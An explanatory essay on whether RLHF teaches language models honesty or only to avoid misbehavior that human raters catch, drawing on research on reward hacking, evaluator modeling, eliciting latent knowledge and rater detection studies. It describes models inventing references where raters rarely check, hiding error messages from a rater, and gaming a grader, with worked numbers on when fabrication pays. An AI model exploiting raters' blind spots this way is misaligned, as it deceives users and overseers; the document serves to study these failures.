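# Is It Cheap for a Language Model to Predict Which Misbehavior Human Raters Will Catch?

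## What raters catch and what a model can learn from it

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word. This training gives it a good deal of information about the world and about the people who wrote the text, but does not make it a useful assistant. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the two methods developers use to make it one. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it on people's judgments of its answers.

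Human raters judge imperfectly. A rater with a few minutes for each answer will penalize a rude remark or an obvious arithmetic error, but may well approve a false claim about a subject she does not know. Here, misbehavior means any output that a fully informed rater would penalize, such as a false claim, invented evidence, or work reported as finished when it is not. The catch rate is the share of misbehaving outputs that raters penalize. It is below 100 percent, and researchers disagree about how training affects the misbehavior that raters miss. Some expect a model to give up a kind of misbehavior altogether once raters have caught enough of it, and others expect it to give up only the part that raters catch.

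### From a rating to a change in the model

The model being trained (the policy) answers the same prompt more than once, and a rater picks the better answer. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them by scoring each answer. They usually train it so that the difference between two answers' scores, passed through a logistic curve, matches how often raters prefer one to the other. An answer one point ahead should win about 73 percent of comparisons.

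From then on, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm compares each score with the policy's usual score on that prompt. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes the next step, in which the algorithm computes how its objective would change with each of the policy's parameters, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that raises the objective. This makes answers that scored above the usual score more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

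Errors can enter this loop because the reward model misjudges what a rater would say, or because the rater misjudges the answer. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on the first kind of error. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against ever evaluating an RLHF system only with the reward model that trained it.

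A better reward model reproduces the raters' errors more faithfully. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it three days later because it endorsed nearly anything people told it. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks had looked good, and test users had preferred the new version.

### Why a penalty reaches only what raters catch

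A hypothetical assistant, when asked for sources, sometimes makes them up, giving a plausible author and journal but a title that doesn't exist. Raters see this on questions about medicine and local history. The medical references usually come with a link, and a rater who clicks on it finds nothing. The local history references typically cite a supposedly out-of-print book, which the rater has no quick way to look for.

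Suppose an invented reference scores one point more than an honest "I could not find a source" if raters miss it, because it makes the answer look better supported, and three points less if they catch it. If the catch rate is c, invention changes the average score by (1 − c) × 1 − c × 3. With a catch rate of 80 percent in medicine, the change is −2.2, so training discourages invention. With a catch rate of 10 percent in local history, it is +0.6, so training encourages invention. The break-even catch rate is 25 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever a missed falsehood scores higher than an honest answer, training rewards the falsehood if the catch rate is low enough.

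*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between two people worried about advanced AI, describes the same selection. Raters reinforce the misrepresentations they miss and discourage the ones they catch, so over time the ones that remain are those that look good. One speaker wonders whether developers could avoid this by collecting all the ratings in advance, so that raters never respond to the policy's own output. He then sees that this only moves the problem, since the policy will exploit the reward model instead.

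*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses a small game to show a limit on evaluation that more diligence cannot remove. An AI system can comply, defect, or pretend, where pretending means serving its own ends as far as it can without any risk of detection. The evaluator observes the same thing whether the system complies or pretends, so it cannot base its decision on the difference, and a misaligned system never has a reason to comply. The game is about deciding whether to deploy a system, but training scores have the same limitation.

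It is still uncertain what the assistant will do about local history. The penalty applies only to references that raters caught, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, changes weights that are used in every answer. A penalty for an invented medical paper may therefore make an invented history book less likely too. Suppose half the questions are medical and half historical. If the policy treats all requests for sources alike, invention lowers its score by 0.8 points on average, and training eliminates it in both fields. If the policy distinguishes the two fields, it can stop inventing references in medicine, keep inventing them in history, and score higher than a policy that is honest in both. The outcome depends on how readily the policy draws a distinction of this kind, and on which one it draws.

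### Three things the policy may learn

Developers hope for honest avoidance, in which the policy stops the misbehavior whether or not a rater would catch it. For example, when asked for a source on a medieval parish, the assistant gives a real one or admits that it has none. The essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers a model that learns only from questions that people can reliably answer. It calls the model the "intended policy" if it keeps answering to the best of its ability on harder questions.

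In surface-cue avoidance, the policy stops the misbehavior only where surface cues correlate with being caught. A surface cue is a feature of the prompt or output that can be identified without knowing the truth or the rater, such as the subject, a confident tone or the presence of a link. For example, the assistant stops inventing papers with links but continues to invent old books. This rule doesn't refer to raters, and it will sometimes fail. If a library has digitized its parish histories, the assistant will still invent one whose existence any rater could check.

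Machine learning has many examples of such rules. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe three in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The first is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The second is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. The third, from programming, is a model that adds a "skip this test" marker to every difficult test without reasoning about how its work will be graded.

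The third possibility is evaluator modeling, in which the policy predicts what its rater will notice in each case and acts on that prediction. Such a policy would not invent parish histories if there were signs that an archivist would read the answer, but it would cite a made-up paper, with a link, in a medical answer if the rater had no internet connection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same term and places this behavior one step beyond exploiting a flawed score in ways that carry over from task to task. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* describes a version called the "training game", in which a system behaves well because it is good at predicting whether bad behavior would be caught and lower its reward.

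Højmark and colleagues describe a small, clear example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4.

A misled rater is not in itself evidence that a policy models its evaluators. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews one of the researchers behind a mathematical account of how RLHF can produce deception. Emmons gives the example of a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. A policy meets the formal definition of deception if, compared with the policy that would serve people best, it makes them overestimate how well things have gone and looks better to them as a result. The definition leaves out, by design, what happens inside the policy. A policy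 that learns by trial and error to hide dirt under the couch therefore meets it just as well as one that predicts where the parents will look.

### Telling them apart

All three policies give honest answers to medical questions. On local history, surface-cue avoidance and evaluator modeling both leave the invented books in place, and only someone who looks for the books can distinguish either policy from honest avoidance. To distinguish those two policies from each other, an experimenter has to separate the cue from the chance of being caught, which normally go together. One way is to change the cue while keeping the chance of being caught the same, for instance by asking for medical references as a printed book list without links and giving the rater a search tool that exposes a missing paper just as often. The other is to keep the question and format the same and change the rater, provided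 the policy has some way to detect the change.

| What the policy has learned | Change the cue, same chance of being caught | Change the rater, same cue |
|---|---|---|
| Honest avoidance | No invented references before or after | No invented references before or after |
| Surface-cue avoidance | Invention rises or falls with the cue | Invention stays as it was |
| Evaluator modeling | Invention stays as it was | Invention falls for a rater who can check and rises for one who cannot |

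An unchanged rate in both columns means honest avoidance only if the rate is close to zero, because a policy that ignores the penalty and invents references for everyone would also show no change. Real policies may mix the three, and then the sizes of the shifts matter more than whether shifts occur.

Changing the cue is the easier manipulation. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) does something similar for truthfulness benchmarks. It compares 131 "surface-flipped" pairs of true and false answers, which its authors checked by hand, with pairs in natural prose. For each pair it reports features such as word count, rate of hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. The pairs test whether a benchmark rewards answers for looking true, and the same design would show whether a trained policy responds to that appearance.

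Changing the rater is harder, because a sentence in the prompt about who will read the answer is itself a cue, and a capable model may distrust it. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style (such as list comprehensions) and the developer preferred the opposite (such as for-loops). The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style, which the researchers call the grader gap, measures how much a model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader.

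They checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They had trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model's gap favored the party it was trained to flatter. In a model that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders, the gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. But the graders in these documents were automated, and most of the tests concerned coding style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, suggests that the same procedure could measure other dispositions. The procedure does not require an automated grader.

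### The dispute, and what "cheap" means in it

Optimists claim that honest avoidance is the easiest of the three to learn. They argue that a policy that misbehaves only when raters won't catch it needs a reliable model of those raters, which takes substantial resources to build and use. Training should therefore favor a policy that stops misbehaving, since it needs no such model.

Pessimists reply that a policy can often learn to avoid what looks bad without modeling the rater. The dialogue on biased ratings quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If errors are that regular, a cue such as the subject or the presence of a link may predict them well enough. Pessimists can also point to Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made people under time pressure more likely to approve wrong answers.

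Both sides argue about how much a rule adds to what a model already has, but they measure it differently. One measure is description length, the number of extra bits needed to specify the rule. "Do not invent references" is short, and "do not invent references in medicine" adds a condition. If that condition is one of a thousand features the model already distinguishes, specifying it takes about ten more bits. Rules that refer to evaluators can be short too. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* suggests, as a vague intuition, that "do that which gets treated as intended behavior" may be simpler than doing what developers intended.

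A short rule may still take a lot of computation every time the model applies it. In an example from the same essay, a system is rewarded for getting cookies. If it wants cookies, it only has to think about how to get them, but if it wants something else, it must reason each time that humans want it to get cookies, that humans are in control for now, and that it should therefore get some. This longer chain of reasoning could take noticeably more computation, and heavy optimization would then push against it, but the author is not convinced that the difference is large for a system that already thinks about its situation.

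It also matters how many caught cases it takes to change a model's behavior, and in which direction the behavior changes. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, a proposal for experiments, Clymer (2025) expects that a few examples can flip a model's inclination to misbehave, whereas becoming sneakier in a robust and general way may require new capabilities, which take many training steps to develop. If so, the model would lose the inclination before it had time to become sneakier in that way.

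Finally, a rule may be easy to learn because the model already represents the feature it depends on. A model that has learned to predict human writing may already represent what people find convincing. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* treats this as a reason for worry, because a system that has to predict people anyway can reuse that machinery to satisfy its raters, while it may have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into plain words. To measure how available a feature is, Clymer proposes asking a model which of several prompts comes from real use rather than from a test, then checking whether training against caught misbehavior works better where the model has trouble telling the two apart. A prompt that contains "2024" is an easy signal, a user's subscription tier is a harder one, and he suspects that news headlines that only imply the year may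 be harder still.

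## Arguments about how much it costs to predict what raters will catch

Optimists and pessimists can agree that "never invent a reference that the rater would catch" takes more information to specify than "never invent a reference". They disagree about how much the condition adds and whether anything in training would favor including it.

### The optimists' argument

The argument for honest avoidance has four premises:

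1. Raters catch a kind of misbehavior often enough for training to push against it.
2. A rule with an exception is longer than the same rule without one.
3. This exception is expensive, because it requires predicting a person: what she knows, what she will look up and what will make her suspicious.
4. When two policies score about equally well, training tends to find the cheaper one.

If all four hold, an assistant that loses points for inventing medical papers will also stop inventing books on local history, even though raters rarely catch those.

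*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* supports the middle two premises by arguing that pretending to be one kind of system while being another is "significantly more work" than simply being the first kind. A deceiver needs plausible lies, which usually means modeling the victim's thinking, and must keep a consistent false story separate from its real beliefs. The essay appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a behavior, and argues that gradient descent would find the shorter program much more easily. It is about an AI system that hides its aims for a long time, but the reasoning also applies to an assistant that hides only the fact that it invented some books.

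The essay also argues that a policy learning to pretend will at first do it badly, and that gradient descent will weaken the parts of the network that cause the slips. Parts that never earn credit eventually get overwritten. The essay makes an exception for hidden behavior that training repeatedly rewards, which covers the invented history books. The argument is therefore strong against behavior that never appears during training, but much weaker against behavior that appears every day and usually goes uncaught.

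The argument is also about next-word prediction, where the network gets detailed feedback on every word. In reinforcement learning, feedback is sparse, and the algorithm has to work out which behavior earned the reward. The essay expresses more concern about reinforcement learning, partly because a policy can reuse the forms of human deceit already learned in pretraining.

### The pessimists' reply and three answers

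Pessimists argue that the exception requires the policy to predict only whether an answer will lose points, not to predict a person. Something visible in the prompt may be enough for that, just as a shoplifter can learn that a store has no cameras without knowing anything about its owner. If the policy already distinguishes printed books from linked papers, the exception adds only one more condition, which was about ten bits in the earlier estimate.

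Optimists can answer that cues are noisy. A policy that relies on a reference's format to predict whether the rater will catch a fake will sometimes invent one that is caught, and each penalty for this discourages invention in general.

They can also answer that raters change. Developers hire new people, give them search tools or replace them with automated graders. A cue that predicted when one group would miss misbehavior may be wrong for the next group. A policy that relied on the cue would then have to learn a new exception, while an honest policy would not.

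Their third answer is that the model may already represent the truth in an easily accessible form. A model that makes up a title may well have some internal sign that it failed to recall a real one. If so, the rule "give a reference only if it is real" also depends on a single available feature, which considerably weakens the pessimists' case. But the policy would still have to turn that sign into words, and a well-known analysis examines how difficult that is.

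### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if a planned sequence of actions is carried out. People watch the predicted footage and choose plans whose footage looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. The predictor's internal computation must reflect the tampering, or it could not forecast the footage correctly.

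The developers add a reporter to extract that information. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases that people understand completely and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones. The report compares two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and translates them into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude. Both give the same answers in every training case, but when the footage shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

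The direct translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. This is a more precise version of the optimists' premise about how hard it is to predict people.

Christiano and colleagues feared that the comparison would reverse once AI systems passed some size, so that imitating a person would be simpler than translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. The simulator's complexity depends on how complicated people are, which doesn't change as AI systems grow. The dictionary's complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, it is fairly simple to translate that into the number of people in a room. If it represents the world as molecules, then atoms, then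 fields, each layer makes the translation longer, and they saw no obvious upper limit.

They were more hopeful about penalizing computation. The simulator has to reason through a person's model of the world for every question, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The computation this saves may grow as the predictor does. But the penalty helps only if the training questions require hard reasoning from the simulator. A question that depends on reading an encrypted message would not help, because both reporters could fail to answer it.

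The three researchers reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible world in which it fails, so they show that the simulator could be simpler but don't claim that it usually would be. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case.

One objection to the claim that simulating people could be simple is that the model has to go through the reasoning that leads people to their answers. The instruction "say what a person would think" is short only because it leaves out the person. On questions that people answer correctly, a simulator therefore does all the computation of a model that just answers the question, and then also attributes the answer to someone else. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals, partly agrees, saying that the simulator presumably contains a description of the human's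 model and does much of the same computation. Some contestants hoped to detect a simulator by testing whether a reporter's internals help another model predict human behavior. The reviewers replied that a scrambled simulator could pass the test and still be simpler than a translator.

The objection holds as long as people's answers are right. When they are wrong, the extra step improves the training score, because a reporter that copies people's mistakes matches the labels better than one that tells the truth. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but mostly set it aside to study what looks like the harder case, in which the labels contain no errors and the two reporters score equally well. In RLHF, the scores are not equal to begin with, because raters make mistakes. If they catch 10 percent of the invented history books, they misrate the other 90 percent. The optimists' fourth premise,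 about policies that score equally well, does not apply to those cases.

### A rule that neither translates nor simulates

Surface-cue avoidance requires neither direct translation nor human simulation. An assistant that goes by the format of a reference may be using neither its own knowledge of which books exist nor a model of the rater. Even if a direct translator needs much less computation than a human simulator, as optimists hope, this rule could need less than either. The objection that predicting people requires reasoning as they do doesn't apply, because a rule like "printed book, no link" involves no reasoning about anyone.

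*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a counterexample that comes close to such a rule. It is aimed at a proposal to penalize a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it relies on. The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera finally shows, so the penalty should favor a reporter that bases its answer on the vault. Suppose, however, that a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will go through with the theft only if no one can notice. Once the reporter has the information that the camera is rigged, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe. It can then answer "yes" without working out whether the theft takes place or simulating a person watching the whole video. In the same way, an assistant that has learned that nobody looks up parish histories does not need to predict how a rater would reason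 about one.

A rule of this kind makes mistakes that a simulator would not make. *ELK prize results* describes a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports the theft the first nine times and stops exactly when a person could no longer see anything, while the direct translator reports it all ten times. A reporter that relied on some cue, such as whether a figure is standing near the camera, would change its answer wherever the cue changed, which could be well before or after the tenth attempt.

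These mistakes lower the policy's score, and continued training can reduce them by adding cues. A policy might learn that it can safely invent printed books unless they are recent or the user has mentioned a library. A policy with two or three such conditions is still using surface cues, but one with several hundred, weighted against one another and adjusted to signs of who is reading, would be hard to distinguish from one that models the evaluator. The two strategies differ in degree, and how much computation a policy needs depends on how far training rewards it for moving toward evaluator modeling.

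### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters miss some misbehavior because they never see the evidence. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Emmons, a co-author, explained their analysis to Filan using the example of dirt under the couch.

In their main example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log of its commands. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log either way, but a failed one leaves no trace if the agent added the instruction. A rater who finds nothing in the log about the software cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

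Suppose a rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −8, and an untouched system at 0. If she believes that an empty log means a hidden failure with probability p, she values the empty log at −8p. Hiding a failure then looks better to her than showing it whenever p is below 62.5 percent (−8p > −5). Even a rater who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is hiding a failure will therefore reward it for doing so. Lang and colleagues calculated a threshold of this kind for their own example, then trained agents on ratings from a simulated rater. The agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the predicted threshold.

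The general result needs only a few definitions. A policy's true value is how good its work is on average, and its apparent value is how good the work looks on average to the rater. The two can differ because some work looks better than it is (overestimation) and some looks worse (underestimation), so:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

With unlimited comparisons from such a rater, and if what she sees depends only on what happened, not on chance, ordinary RLHF favors the policy with the highest apparent value. Suppose the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value. Going from it to the best-looking policy raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. The rise in overestimation is the deception that Emmons described, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They call it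 overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation in a way that makes the work itself worse, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's progress and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two.

This result describes the best policy under the ratings, but not how long training takes to find it or how much computation it uses. The software example does show that the best-rated policy can be very simple, since "always throw error messages away" contains no model of the rater. But the simulated agents were far simpler than language models, so their success in finding the rule is only weak evidence of how easily a language model would find a similar one among many others.

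The optimists' point that raters change seems more complicated in this setting. Emmons told Filan that the problem would disappear if raters always judged outcomes correctly, but that even a perfectly rational rater may lack the evidence to do so, as when a robot cleans a room that has no camera. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't simply solve the problem either. Filan pointed out that if she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of deception, the policy will go to unnecessary lengths to prove it isn't deceiving her, and if she thinks the chance is 1 percent, it will deceive her. Her beliefs are correct only if the policy they lead to deceives her as often as she expects.

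Developers could instead correct for what the rater could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases, giving the learning algorithm an exact description of the simulated rater's beliefs. The algorithm found the truly best policy in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the values the rater places on the two outcomes, and an algorithm could assign a very high value to the outcome with suppressed errors. Only a learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, can decide between such possibilities.

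### Which features a network picks up

Research on shortcut learning studies this kind of bias. A shortcut is, roughly, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about, like the hospital markings that the pneumonia classifier had learned to read. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed formal definition. It defines one feature as a shortcut with respect to another if a model wrongly relies more on the first, which shows on examples where the two features favor different answers. An invented local history book is such an example for the assistant, because the book's nonexistence is a reason not to cite it, while the fact that nobody will look for it counts in favor.

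*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) argues that whether a network uses a feature depends on both the feature's predictivity, meaning how well it indicates the right output, and its availability, meaning whatever makes a model use the feature more than the statistics alone would justify. In experiments on generated data that varied both, nonlinear models were more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and deeper models more prone than shallow ones. Language models are deep and nonlinear, but results from generated data may not carry over to a model trained on ratings.

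*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) suggests that a feature's availability depends on how easily it can be decoded from a network before training. When several features predicted the label equally well, the network could come to rely mainly on the most easily decoded one. Sometimes it favored an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the label better. The neglected features often remained partly decodable. For the assistant, this would mean that a policy could come to act on a cue while the network still contained information about whether the book exists.

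*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that, in earlier work, Lovering and colleagues could predict how much a feature would influence a pretrained model's decisions from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provided. The 2023 paper also found a preference for easily extracted features when models were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

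Both sides can use these findings. Pessimists can say that whether a reference has a link must be among the easiest features to extract from a text, and much easier than whether the cited book exists. Optimists can say that a large pretrained model may represent the truth of common claims about as accessibly as their format, and that networks sometimes ignore a predictive feature because another is easier. If truth were the easier feature, this bias would make the model more honest than its ratings justify. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gives optimists a little more support by reporting that adding simple template explanations to the examples in a prompt could change which feature a model relied on. But prompts do not change a model's weights, so explanations might not have the same effect during training.

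The shortcut problem that raters create also differs from the usual one. Usually, the shortcut and the intended feature both work on the training data and give different answers only on new data, so a network that prefers the intended feature does no worse in training. With ratings, the two give different answers during training, in every case that the raters miss, and in those cases the shortcut gets more reward. A bias toward truth would have to be strong enough to outweigh that difference in reward. The size of the difference depends on how well the cue predicts what raters do.

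### A worked example

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 false claims during training. Raters can check 600 of them and catch 80 percent of those, or 480. Of the 400 they cannot check, they catch 10 percent, or 40. Altogether they catch 520.

Someone who knew nothing about the claims and had to guess which ones the raters caught would do best to guess "caught" every time, and would be right 52 percent of the time. Someone who knew only whether each claim was checkable would guess "caught" for the checkable claims and "missed" for the others, and would be right about 480 of the first group and 360 of the second, or 84 percent of the total.

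Knowing whether a claim is checkable removes about 0.38 bits of uncertainty about whether raters caught it. Without this cue, the uncertainty is 0.999 bits, almost that of a coin toss. With it, the uncertainty is 0.722 bits for checkable claims and 0.469 for the others, which averages 0.621 across all claims.

The exception takes about ten bits to describe, and the cue saves that many bits in describing the raters' verdicts after 27 claims. Gradient descent doesn't literally minimize description length, and a real policy also needs to store the two catch rates. But 27 is small compared with the thousands of comparisons in a typical training run, so the exception takes few bits relative to what the cue can save.

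Now suppose raters catch 55 percent of the checkable claims and 45 percent of the others. They catch 510 in all, so guessing "caught" every time is right 51 percent of the time. The one-cue rule is right 55 percent of the time. The cue carries about 0.007 bits per claim, so it would take about 1,440 claims to make up the ten bits. For these raters, the optimists' premise that the exception is hard to learn is much closer to the truth. To predict them better, a policy would need to know more about each claim than whether it was checkable.

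We can test the optimists' answer about noise with the earlier example of raters who catch 80 and 10 percent, by supposing that the policy is wrong one time in five about whether a claim is checkable.

| Situation | Right when always guessing "caught" | Right with the one-cue rule | Bits per claim | Claims needed to save ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters catch 80% and 10%, cue always read correctly | 52% | 84% | 0.38 | 27 |
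| Raters catch 80% and 10%, cue misread one time in five | 52% | 70% | 0.12 | 82 |
| Raters catch 55% and 45%, cue always read correctly | 51% | 55% | 0.007 | about 1,440 |

Misreading the cue loses the policy about two thirds of the information, but the exception still looks easy to learn. Raters now catch 29 percent of the claims that the policy takes to be uncheckable, because some of them were checkable after all. With the scores assumed earlier for invented references, invention stops gaining points at a catch rate of 25 percent. So a cue that predicts the raters correctly 70 percent of the time would give the policy no reason to keep inventing anything. With these numbers, the exception stops gaining points once the policy misreads more than about 15 percent of claims. In the case where raters catch 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, invention loses points in both,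 however well the policy reads the cue.

The effect of changing raters depends on how the new raters differ from the old ones. If they have the same blind spots, none of the figures change. Suppose instead that half the ratings come from people who catch 80 percent of the checkable claims and 10 percent of the others, and half come from local historians, who catch 10 percent of the checkable claims and 80 percent of the others. If the policy cannot tell who is rating, the catch rate is 45 percent for both kinds of claim. Whether the first group can check a claim then doesn't predict whether it will be caught, and invention loses points everywhere. If the policy can tell the historians from the other raters, for instance because their prompts look different, the exception becomes worthwhile again but requires a second cue.

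How hard it is to predict what raters will catch depends on the raters as well as on the model. If their misses follow something visible in the text, a single feature predicts them well, and the optimists' argument fails at its third premise. But if the misses are close to random, or differ between raters in ways the policy can't detect, no single feature is enough, and the policy would need to model its raters to do better than it would by being honest.

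## Studies of which errors human raters miss

The raters in the worked example, who caught 80 percent of one kind of false claim and 10 percent of another, were hypothetical. Studies of real raters measure three different things. Detection studies measure whether people notice errors, which requires a more careful reader to find the errors that the first readers missed. Trust studies measure how much people say they believe an answer. Preference studies record which of two answers people choose, which is the kind of data RLHF also uses.

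These measures can differ. A rater may notice a false date and still choose the answer that contains it because the other answer refuses to help. She may also distrust an answer without finding anything wrong with it. An error lowers a policy's score only if it changes people's choices, so the share of errors that people detect is at best a rough upper limit on the catch rate.

### Errors that people could have checked

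Summaries are among the easiest texts to check, because the reader can compare them with the original. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examines summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which human annotators labeled summaries for factual consistency. The researchers asked a language model to list possible errors, and to include too many rather than too few, then had people reject the false alarms. Of 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, 128 (26 percent) contained an inconsistency.

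This figure shows that people often miss errors they are able to check, but calculating a catch rate would also require the number of bad summaries that the first annotators labeled correctly. The annotators only had to compare two texts, which took no expertise or search engine. This could be somewhat reassuring, because if raters miss many checkable errors, checkability predicts their verdicts less well than the worked example assumed.

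Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied chatbot answers on medical subjects, where checking is harder. One group of annotators marked factual errors, and a language model proposed further candidates. Medical experts and fact-checkers working from evidence then judged the results. The first annotators often missed errors that the later judges confirmed. The language model found additional errors but missed some that the annotators had caught. Cecil and Freedman also warn that estimates of the number of errors depend on who judges them, and with what expertise and evidence. This complicates the idea of a fully informed rater, since two well-informed judges may disagree about what she would penalize.

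### Confident answers

The best evidence on a single cue comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative, as if very knowledgeable. Others asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, looked for factual and other errors in 1,500 answers. Because tone might change how many errors a model makes, the three researchers also checked 300 of these answers themselves.

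| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column only estimates the crowdworkers' detection rate, because not all their marks were correct and the two groups did not judge quite the same answers. The researchers had only about 60 answers in each tone (300 across five sets of instructions), so their percentages are based on perhaps 15 wrong answers at most. They also describe their own annotations as not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers marked errors more often in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones, so some of those marks were probably false alarms. A hesitant tone may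 make people suspicious of an answer whether or not it is wrong.

The same pattern appeared in errors that raters can detect without outside knowledge, where an answer misrepresents something in the request itself. Crowdworkers marked these errors 58 percent as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, 33 percent as often in answers written with no instruction, and 13 percent as often in assertive answers. Complexity made little difference. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in simple answers and about a quarter as often in complex ones, although Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to make an answer seem more knowledgeable.

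In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues examined how much an error lowers an answer's score once people notice it. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and a different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less. A rater might well treat "I could not find a source" as a refusal, and so score it lower than an answer with an invented reference. This lends some support to the earlier assumption that a missed invention scores higher than an honest admission.

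The crowdworkers' judgments of fact also seemed to depend on their general impression of an answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people subconsciously decide early whether an answer is good and then judge the details accordingly.

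Later evidence on tone is thin. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent, well-structured answers invite trust, so evaluators tend to resolve contradictions and fill gaps themselves. It also reports that evaluators skimmed and matched keywords instead of checking the answers. These findings fit the 2023 result, but they don't separate tone from fluency or structure. There seems to be no later experiment that varies tone alone and counts the errors raters miss, so the size of the effect with current models is unclear.

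### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT whatever they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and others got links picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. Citations appeared as numerals, and people saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one.

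Participants' trust ratings were 0.39 points higher for answers with relevant citations than for answers with none, after adjustment for age, education and other participant characteristics. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, and about 0.13 points higher than those with none. This last difference is small compared with the variation in ratings, which was typically more than two points. Participants did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one. The analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the reported standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

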